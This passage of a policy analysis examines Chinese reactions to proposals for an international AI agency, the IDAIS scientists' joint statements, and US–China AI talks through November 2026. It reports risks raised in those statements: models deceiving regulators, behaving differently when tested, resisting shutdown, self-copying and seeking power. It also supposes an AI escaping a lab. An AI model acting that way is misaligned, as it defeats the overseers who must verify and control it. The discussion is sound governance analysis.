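Su and Jia's article is the clearest Chinese response to a named agency proposal, because it discusses Guterres's call for a body like the IAEA. They write that American hawks promote the Cold War comparison to rally voters and justify a harder line on China. But they do not call Guterres's agency an instrument of containment, which would be a strange charge because Beijing supports him as UN Secretary-General. Searches found no Chinese commentary that names OpenAI's 2023 plan or Belfield's chip treaty and calls it containment, although the charge would be easy to make against Belfield's treaty,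 which builds on American export controls.

Chinese authors have written more about the proposals of American companies, especially Anthropic's. On 14 May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that measures such as tighter chip controls might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Tang and Hu (2026) replied that true high-tech companies despise the suppression of foreign competitors. A Fudan University centre was more measured about a policy essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It summarised his framework for governing AI and noted that the proposals overlapped closely with his company's interests.

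Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 drew the strongest reaction. He argued that the AI industry should slow down to allow more time to manage the risks, and that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He believed these steps would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

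The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, described the Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the newspaper claimed in an editorial that the real aim was to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and exclude it from global AI governance. The editorial makes the containment argument, but against a proposal for companies to slow down rather than one for an international agency.

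China Daily, whose English edition addresses foreign readers, made a similar case. After Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei, the editors compared the three companies' coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the editors' list of motives: to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested in American AI. The foreign ministry gave a briefer response, which spoke of "fearmongering".

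Sources differ on whether the commerce ministry was responding to the essay. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. But *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), a summary on the site ChinaTechNews, links the ministry's remarks to a different dispute, over American claims that Chinese companies had copied the abilities of American models on an industrial scale.

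In People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. This criticism is fair because it rests on what Amodei wrote. Xiao Qian and the robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan focused more on motives. Xiao said that Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper Chinese open-source models, and Liu said that frightening descriptions of AI raise a company's valuation. Both may be right, but a company can profit from a true warning, and Liu himself said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

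Amodei combines the two requests because American companies would lose their lead if they slowed down and Chinese companies did not, and he wants chip controls to compensate. NDTV reports that he called China's possible refusal to slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his plan. From Beijing's perspective, however, American companies would slow down by choice, while Chinese companies would slow down because they could not buy chips.

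### How far the replies succeed

Some proposals, such as Altman's in 2023, would bind American companies first. These companies train most of the world's strongest models, so inspectors applying the same threshold to every country would probably spend more time in California than in Hangzhou. The slowdown that Amodei proposed would also delay his own company. Without the chip controls, an American slowdown would benefit Chinese developers, and China Daily's complaint about being left out of the club would make little sense.

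The containment reading also treats American companies, scholars and the US government as one actor, though they disagree. Stan remarks that the commerce ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy. Within a day or so, President Trump rejected the calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His words confirm Chinese fears that Washington wants to stay ahead, but they also show that he did not plan to do so through a slowdown. Since his administration also rejects any international regulator, an IAEA-style agency could hardly be its chosen tool. A later administration might think differently, and Beijing has to consider how a permanent institution would work under that one too.

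A second reply is that important people in China also fear losing control of AI. A Chinese standards body released an updated safety framework on the day China Daily published its editorial, warning that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which systems help to build their own successors. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* notes that Amodei had cited the same danger in arguing for caution. MIRI adds that the standards body listed deception and disobedience among the risks of advanced models, and discussed industry reports of models resisting shutdown. In the interview translated by Pekingnology, Xue Lan called loss of control the most concerning kind of risk.

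Even the Global Times editorial argued that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely. China Daily wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". So the Chinese critics mostly accept that the danger could be real. They object to who makes the rules, and negotiators can address that objection.

The third reply comes from China's own nuclear record. Beijing attacked the NPT before joining it in 1992, and now defends it at the UN. Jiang notes that China's November 2025 white paper on arms control and nonproliferation was its first to devote a chapter to new fields, including AI. Beijing would not have included AI in that document if it saw nonproliferation as only a Western trick.

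This reply is awkward because China accepted the nuclear order as one of the five states with the lightest duties. Its record shows that it can live with a hierarchy when it is near the top. An AI treaty that gave the United States and China special rights might therefore suit Beijing better than its speeches suggest. But it would break China's promise of equality to developing countries, some of which would then have the same complaint China had in 1968.

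### Terms that would answer the objection

An agency could meet the containment objection in several ways, and Chinese texts contain parts of each.

| Term | Fear it addresses | Closest Chinese request | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thresholds | The leaders would write rules for everyone else | "Equal rules" in the 2023 Initiative; a global testing standard in a July 2026 position paper | What to measure and where to set the limit |
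| Joint control of inspection | Foreigners would hold the data and the switches | "Equal decision-making"; Xiao's call for an international mechanism | Who would choose the inspectors and hold the keys |
| Access to chips in return | China would open its laboratories and remain under embargo | Opposition to export barriers; technical help for poorer countries | An offer to exchange one for the other |

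Chinese officials have come closest to asking for equal thresholds. In a position paper submitted to a UN cybersecurity meeting in New York and covered by Global Times, China proposed a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity risk of large AI models. It also told countries not to pursue "digital intelligence hegemony" in the name of national priority. A common test is a good start, because a model would get the same score whoever built it. But the proposal covers only cybersecurity risk, and Global Times did not report who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed.

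Under joint control, mixed teams would carry out inspections, and both sides would examine monitoring equipment before it was installed. For chips, engineers could split the digital keys so that no software update or shutdown order would work without both Chinese and American approval. That would remove the fear that the United States could secretly disable the chips, though each government could then block action against itself.

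Searches found no Chinese author who has asked for arrangements of this kind. Xiao, who goes furthest, explains why China sees American policy as containment, then suggests exploring an "authoritative international mechanism" within the UN framework to regulate AI-related behaviour and protect everyone involved. She also wants China and the United States to agree on security red lines and stop moving them outwards. She does not say whether the mechanism would have inspectors, but she clearly does not think American containment rules out a strong institution.

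Access to chips in return for inspection would be closest to the original nuclear bargain, but no Chinese request for it turned up either. An opinion article in China Daily in March 2026 said that an international coordination mechanism should include technical assistance for developing countries. Such assistance, for example training officials in Africa, would not ease the embargo on China.

Beijing may have good reasons not to ask for chips as a reward for good behaviour. Chinese officials describe access to technology as a right, and accepting such a reward would concede that someone may withhold it. The chips are also worth less to China as its own manufacturers improve, and after the H20 affair its regulators would want to inspect them thoroughly first. An American offer to lift the chip controls would still be the most direct test of whether the aim is containment, because a government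 that wanted only to hold China back would never make it.

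## Chinese scientists who call for international oversight

About 25 people based in China, most of them computer scientists, have signed statements calling for international checks on advanced AI. They signed them at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where Chinese and Western experts write joint statements. Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first meeting with two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu.

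From 2023 to 2025, the signatories called for more and more international mechanisms, but in 2026 they returned to proposing measures that governments could take at home.

### Ditchley, October 2023: registration at home

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI summit at Bletchley. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the statement in English and Chinese. Four of the 19 signatories worked in China: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the government-backed Beijing Academy of AI.

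They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and modified versions. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track accidents and require frontier developers to undergo independent audits. If a system crossed an agreed "red line", its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with all its copies.

Nearly all of this is work for national regulators. At the international level, the signatories asked only for a "coordination process" and a network of safety institutions, which Beijing could easily accept. Registering copies of open-source models would be harder, both because China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced the same month, encourages open-source release and because people can make copies on their own computers.

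The Chinese text is at least as strong as the English. AI "may" pose an existential risk in the English version and will pose one in the Chinese. Both versions call for developers to satisfy regulators that a system won't cross the red lines, but the Chinese adds that they do this to obtain approval, which sounds more like a licensing requirement. These differences may be accidents of translation, but they suggest that nobody weakened the statement for Chinese readers.

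### Beijing, March 2024: red lines and audits of national rules

Thirteen of the roughly two dozen signatories of the second statement were from China. They included Xue Lan, the governance scholar at Tsinghua, and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also signed. The rules would cover both companies.

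IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of the above.

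To enforce these limits, the signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds. National regulators would adopt common requirements, and developers would have to show that their systems did not cross the red lines. Countries whose regulations were found by an international audit to fall short of the common standard would lose access to global markets.

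The auditors would examine a country's rules and might never enter a laboratory, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. This is less intrusive than IAEA safeguards, but the penalty is harsher than anything the IAEA can impose by itself. Even if all the main powers agreed to the arrangement, Beijing would worry about who controlled the audit.

The signatories recalled that cooperation between scientists and governments during the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". They also asked for multilateral institutions that would stop the "proliferation" of the most dangerous technologies while giving everyone access to the benefits, which is close to the bargain behind the IAEA. Su and Jia, the Shanghai scholars who reject the nuclear analogy, would dislike this nuclear vocabulary. But the signatories used the history mainly to argue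 that rivals can cooperate, which does not depend on AI being similar to uranium.

The next day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. IDAIS does not name the officials or report any commitment from them.

### Venice and Shanghai: an international body that verifies

The statement from the third IDAIS meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, comes closest to proposing an IAEA for AI. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists eleven signatories from China, and another list from the organisers adds Zhang Ya-Qin.

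IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes an "international body" that would begin by bringing national AI safety authorities together. It would ensure that states adopted minimum precautions, including model registration and "tripwires" (warning signs agreed in advance). Over time, it could set standards for verification, with incentives for compliance and penalties for noncompliance.

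The signatories also wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research into ways for states to check one another's claims, including "declarations of significant training runs". Nuclear safeguards also rely on checking states' claims. For AI, the statement suggests using independent audits, record-keeping software, and mechanisms built into chips.

Less than a year later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its chips could reveal their location or be shut down remotely. Yao, Xue and Fu had signed a text that treats monitoring hardware as a possible basis for agreement, while the regulator saw something similar as a threat. The two views are compatible if the issue is who controls the hardware. The Venice statement calls for international teams to develop the verification methods and try to break them, which would answer part of the Chinese objection to American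 equipment. It doesn't call for joint control of the equipment once it is in use.

The plan depends on governments keeping safety cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities, as the signatories ask. That would be difficult because a test of whether a model can design a pathogen also shows how good the model is at biology, so each side would learn something about the other's progress.

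The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive people. Its statement warned that some existing systems show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The signatories wanted mandatory safety evaluations, research into systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

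Deception by AI models makes outside checks more necessary and harder. An honest company could give inspectors a false picture if its model behaved well in tests and differently afterwards. IAEA inspectors have to allow for governments that hide uranium, but the uranium does not change when they measure it.

Fifteen of the 32 people on the Shanghai list were from China. They included Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu, and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. These two, one of whom is Wei Kai, the director of the academy's AI institute, are the signatories closest to the government. Zeng is not on the list, and neither is Zhou Bowen, who attended the meeting and whose Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host it. Their absence could have many explanations.

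The meeting ended on 25 July. The next day, in the same city, Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO, whose published aims do not include verification.

### London, April 2026: back to national measures

Yao and Zhang also signed the fifth statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement concerns criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year.

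The signatories asked each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test models. Governments and developers would agree on thresholds of cyber capability, and a model that reached one would be tested before release and might be delayed. The signatories wanted this in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but did not say whether it would be national or international. They also called for identity checks on users of the most dangerous models, sharing of information about threats, and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

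In the statement, they wrote that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, but they did not call for an international AI body. The only existing organisation they suggested working with was Interpol, as an example of the bodies that could help identify attackers.

The change of subject probably explains much of this. A new agency would take years to set up, and the signatories were worried about the coming year. Both governments also want to stop criminals from attacking hospitals and power grids, and they can do so without inspecting each other's laboratories. But some signatories may also have thought it useless to ask again, since Washington had by then told the Security Council that it rejected centralised international control.

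### How the demands compare with what the IAEA does

| Demand | Where it appears | Does the IAEA do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of powerful models or training runs | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice | Partly. States account for nuclear material, but they report it to the agency |
| Red lines | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Partly. It checks the ban on diverting material to weapons; the NPT sets the general ban |
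| Independent audits of developers | Ditchley, Venice | Partly. Its inspectors visit sites, but on the agency's behalf |
| International audit of national rules | Beijing | No close match |
| International verification | Venice, Shanghai | Yes, through safeguards |
| Common safety standards | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Yes, though they are mostly voluntary |
| Broad sharing of benefits | Ditchley, Beijing | Yes, through technical assistance |
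| Loss of market access for rule-breakers | Beijing, Venice | No. It suspends privileges and reports to the Security Council |
| Proof or tests of safety before release | All five | No. National regulators license reactors |

Verification, the closest match to the IAEA model, appears in only two of the five statements, and the Venice signatories put it off until researchers had developed methods for it. The Beijing and Venice texts also leave out most of what diplomats would argue about, such as who would vote and how a state could appeal a finding.

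The statements do not mention the United Nations, although Chinese officials insist that any AI institution should be part of it. "Multilateral institutions" and "an international body" could mean a UN agency, a treaty organisation like the IAEA, or a group of safety institutes. Chinese scientists could therefore sign without contradicting their government, and Americans without endorsing the UN.

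### Other appeals with Chinese signatures

Most of the other international appeals contain less about institutions. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 ranks the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng signed it, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). MIRI notes that he had also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

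Yao and Xue helped write "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", published in Science in May 2024. Singer and colleagues quote its warning of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Co-writing a scientific article usually takes more commitment than signing an open letter, so this is good evidence that the two men take the danger seriously.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025, bears more directly on the idea of an agency. Its signatories asked governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" that would hold every advanced AI provider to the same thresholds. The deadline for the agreement was the end of 2026, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The call's *Individual Signatories* list includes Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu; Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing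 Academy of AI; Liang Zheng, vice dean of Xue's institute at Tsinghua; Zhan Xianyuan, also of Tsinghua; and Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Tang and Huang had each signed an earlier IDAIS statement, so the call added only a few new Chinese names.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Searches did not establish which Chinese scientists signed it. A ban would need a way to detect secret projects, but we cannot infer from a signature whom the signatory would trust to look for them.

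Yao, Xue and Zhang also sat on the steering committee of Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets out principles for safe AI such as "interruptibility" and "human oversight". AI inspectors would need standards of this kind to know what to test.

### The reasoning of Yao, Zeng, Xue and Zhang

Yao wants control over AI because of how powerful it could become. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves. He warned that if they did nothing, they would be "eliminated", through the nature of the machines or through malicious people. According to MIRI, he added in June 2025 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. He did not say in these remarks who should control AI, and his signatures on the joint statements are better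 evidence of his view on that.

Zeng doubts that anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe. He briefed the Security Council in July 2023, at the meeting where Guterres raised the idea of an IAEA-style agency. He said that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He added that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that doing so might take decades.

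If he is right, an agency could not certify a superintelligent system as safe for a long time, and until then would have to make sure nobody built one. That job would be simpler in one way because inspectors would look for forbidden projects instead of judging whether a system was safe enough. It would also require more of China and the United States, because both would have to give up a technology that might be decisive.

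At the end of April 2026, Zeng and Xue raised their concerns at a public panel on Capitol Hill with two Western researchers, at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng repeated that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. The panellists compared the task with Cold War arms control, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

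Sanders pointed out that countries had worked together against nuclear war and pandemics, and asked Xue whether they had done the same for AI. "Not enough and not very effective," Xue replied, according to the transcript in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He attributed this to uncertainty about the risks, technology that changes faster than the rules, and geopolitics, which keeps the main AI countries from designing an effective mechanism together.

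His remedies were modest. He suggested that the United States and China develop safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols together, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He also proposed "safe zones" where researchers from both countries could work on mutual recognition of standards and shared monitoring of risks. Researchers there might develop good test methods, but either government could decline to use them.

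The regulation Xue describes inside China also differs from an inspectorate. He told Sanders that governments and companies should stop "playing the game of cat and mouse" and that regulators should avoid heavy punishment when a nudge might work. Inspectors, however, have to allow for the possibility of cheating. Xue also signed the Beijing statement, which includes enforcement mechanisms and a threat to market access. The two positions are probably compatible, because he makes an exception for "clear danger to public interests" and the red lines cover such dangers. He may also have been proposing what he thought the two governments could agree to in 2026.

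Zhang Ya-Qin has mainly emphasized safety research. At Ditchley he called it "crucial" for governments and companies to invest heavily in frontier AI safety, and the Ditchley statement asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. The evidence that he supports an international body is mainly his signature on at least four of the five statements.

### What the signatures show

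The signatories are a small group invited by the organisers, and their signatures do not commit their employers. People often sign a consensus statement because they agree with most of it, so the text also hides disagreement. The four published lists of signatories, from Ditchley to Shanghai, include nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei. Zhipu's chief executive signed a statement supporting registration and audits, but this does not show that the company supports them, much less that it would accept foreign inspectors.

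The government does listen to some of them. Singer and colleagues describe Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance, and Xi Jinping wrote Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. Several also helped build CnAISDA, the network that represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes.

These scientists would probably not keep signing if the leadership strongly objected. Two of the five meetings took place in China, and both ended with presentations to senior officials. So it seems that prominent Chinese experts are allowed to publicly support international verification of AI. This matters because Chinese academics watch the limits of political debate closely. But the government gives up nothing by tolerating such support, and officials may find it useful for respected scientists to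 reassure foreigners while diplomats promise less.

The scientists' warnings later appeared in official texts, and Xi himself spoke of preventing a loss of control in July 2026. Official texts also mention tests, early warning and emergency response. Searches found no Chinese government proposal that includes the scientists' other demands, an international audit and verification of other states' declarations.

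Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues with the 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell and the meetings of Eastern and Western scientists during the Cold War. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting and so has an interest in a flattering comparison. Even so, the dialogues could realistically help if the two governments ever wanted to negotiate, because they could call on people who already knew each other and had thought about how to check a declaration.

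### What remains when only Chinese bodies sign

Sixteen Chinese science and technology organisations, including the Chinese Association for AI, have issued their own initiative on global AI governance. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*, an undated summary, lists its main elements as improving people's lives, maintaining security and preventing risks, fairness, balanced development, exchange and mutual learning, and building consensus. The organisations present themselves as neutral professional bodies that can support evidence-based rules, help set standards and train people.

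Some of the joint statements' demands appear in this list. The organisations want to prevent risks, and they support common standards, scientific exchange and a fair distribution of benefits. The summary omits model registration, red lines, independent audits, an international verification body and penalties. It leaves out almost everything that would oblige a government or company to accept outside scrutiny, and what it does include is very close to the official Global AI Governance Initiative.

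The speakers quoted with the initiative also raised more immediate dangers. Cui Yong, a professor at Tsinghua, cited telecom fraud using AI agents, cross-border data leaks, and the question of who is responsible when a machine makes a decision. National police forces and regulators can handle most of these problems without an international inspectorate.

Another speaker, Liang Zheng, had signed the red-lines call. He said that governance was not keeping pace with technology and that countries found it hard to reach a consensus. He had personally supported verifiable international limits, but the collective text he helped present includes only general aims. The difference may be due as much to the kind of document as to anyone's beliefs. Sixteen organisations have to agree on the wording, and such Chinese professional bodies work under official supervision, so they are unlikely to demand something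 that the foreign ministry has avoided.

The founding text of the West Bund Dialogue, an earlier Chinese network for discussing AI safety, has a similar character. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a district government and several other bodies launched the network in July 2024. Its founding principles are public benefit, science, responsibility and agility, and it promises to share knowledge about risks and build credible cooperation between institutions. Huawei and the research institutes of Alibaba and Tencent joined as co-sponsors, though none of these companies appears on the four IDAIS lists. Companies are evidently more willing to support a forum for sharing knowledge than a demand for audits, and this is probably as true of American companies as of Chinese ones.

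Chinese institutions sometimes go further. Singer and colleagues report that Xue led the drafting of a paper in which several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good, a phrase the Venice signatories used in their title two months later. Zeng and his colleagues, along with contributors from Brazil and Russia, helped to write the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the UN-centred proposal for cross-border evaluations of frontier AI. It is the closest a Chinese-led body has come to the Venice statement.

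## Safety cooperation China has accepted without an agency

China has discussed AI safety with other governments since 2023 without waiting for the UN institution it says it supports. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain, sent officials to talks in Geneva, agreed with President Biden that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and agreed with President Trump to hold a regular dialogue. Even a weak agency would require more than China has accepted so far. China has exchanged views and promised to send warnings, but it has not publicly agreed to let anyone abroad check what it reports.

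| Step | What China accepted | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Joint study of the risks of frontier AI; national safety policies | No means in the text |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Nothing to check |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No means in the text |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | More talks; a channel for reporting AI incidents | Each side relies on the other's reports |
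| Trump–Xi meeting, November 2026 | Human control of AI, which Washington says covers major military operations | No means announced |

### Bletchley and Geneva

China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, at Britain's AI Safety Summit. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to identify the risks together, build a shared scientific understanding of them, and develop safety policies at home, which could differ from country to country. These terms suited China, which had called for respect for national differences in its own Initiative two weeks earlier. The signatories set up no way to check whether governments kept these promises.

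The summit came closest to oversight on its second day, when a smaller group of governments and several AI companies backed a plan for governments to test new models before release. China did not join that group, but its absence is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept, because Western governments had their own reasons not to share such tests with it.

The Declaration led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel that included an expert nominated by China. China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. The Chinese company Zhipu signed a separate set of voluntary commitments, in which developers promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model too risky. No outsider could compel Zhipu to keep these commitments.

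Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. The American side said it had raised Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry and repeated its support for the UN. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no second round while Biden was in office. A 2025 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the outcomes of the bilateral discussions "modest" (Camp and Bachman, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

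### Human control over nuclear weapons

Camp and Bachman consider the Biden–Xi statement of 16 November 2024 the most significant advance in those discussions. In Lima, the two presidents affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman describe this as an agreement not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems, which is slightly broader than what the presidents said. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a military could abide by it and still use AI to detect incoming missiles or to recommend a response to a president with ten minutes to decide.

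Nobody outside either military can check the promise. An inspector would have to examine the software and procedures of a nuclear command system, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and engineers could change the software after the inspector left. The presidents could make the promise anyway because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, so they gave up little and had little reason to cheat. Limits on frontier AI would be a harder case because both governments badly want the technology they would be limiting.

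By May 2026, eighteen months after the statement, hardly any further cooperation on AI had followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report from that month.

### The dialogue of 2026 and its incident channel

According to the same AFP report, the restart came in May 2026, when Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

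The first exchange took place in New York in September, during a round of trade talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to a Chinese state television report carried in Wallstreetcn's *商务部* (2026). The commerce ministry said follow-up work would also go through the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the "next round" in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

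The two governments describe the arrangement differently. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Washington described the November talks as the first. Beijing calls it an AI dialogue and counts the New York exchange as the first round. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials nevertheless kept using "artificial intelligence".

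This is mostly harmless, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It could cause trouble if the two sides ever wrote rules together. Many specialists use "superintelligence" only for future systems, so under their definition a duty to report incidents involving superintelligence could cover nothing that exists today.

Bessent has been more specific than any Chinese official about what the two sides might discuss. In September he mentioned procedures for responding to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. On 10 November he said in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report published on ChinaTechNews,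 adds that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

These are close to the concerns in the scientists' London statement of April 2026. Exchanging test methods is the most promising item for anyone who wants an agency, because inspectors would need agreed methods to do anything useful. But a government can share its test methods without revealing the results.

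The US–China incident channel resembles the IAEA's system for reporting nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed to a convention that obliges them to report accidents whose radiation could cross a border, and the IAEA passes the reports on to other countries. The US and China would report incidents directly to each other, without involving an agency or any other country.

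The channel's usefulness depends on details that neither government has published. Public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Staffing matters because officials may decline to talk, as the Chinese defence minister did when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

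A government also has reasons to keep quiet about an accident. By issuing a warning, it might reveal what its best models can do or admit that one of them had damaged something abroad. Nuclear accidents are hard to hide because radiation drifts, and Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout before Moscow admitted the accident. But an AI system that copied itself out of a laboratory might leave no trace that foreigners could link to its developer. Governments would therefore probably use the channel mainly for incidents that the other side was likely to discover anyway. The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake, such as Washington blaming the Chinese military for an escaped AI agent's attack on an American power company.

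### Shenzhen and the meeting due in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying first that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker, because a general could approve an invasion and then leave drones to choose every target. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, similarly asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

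VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account is vaguer and says nothing specific about armed forces. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". China had already used almost the same words in its 2023 Initiative, so the published text commits it to nothing new. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

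If Bessent's account is right, Xi accepted more in private than his government has put in writing. China would also give up more under this promise than it did under the nuclear one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and a rule that people must approve important actions would take away some of that speed.

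The Shenzhen meeting was separate from the next round of the AI dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gave the date of that round as 27 November and described several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. Searches up to 4 December found no report that the round had taken place, so it is unknown whether it did.

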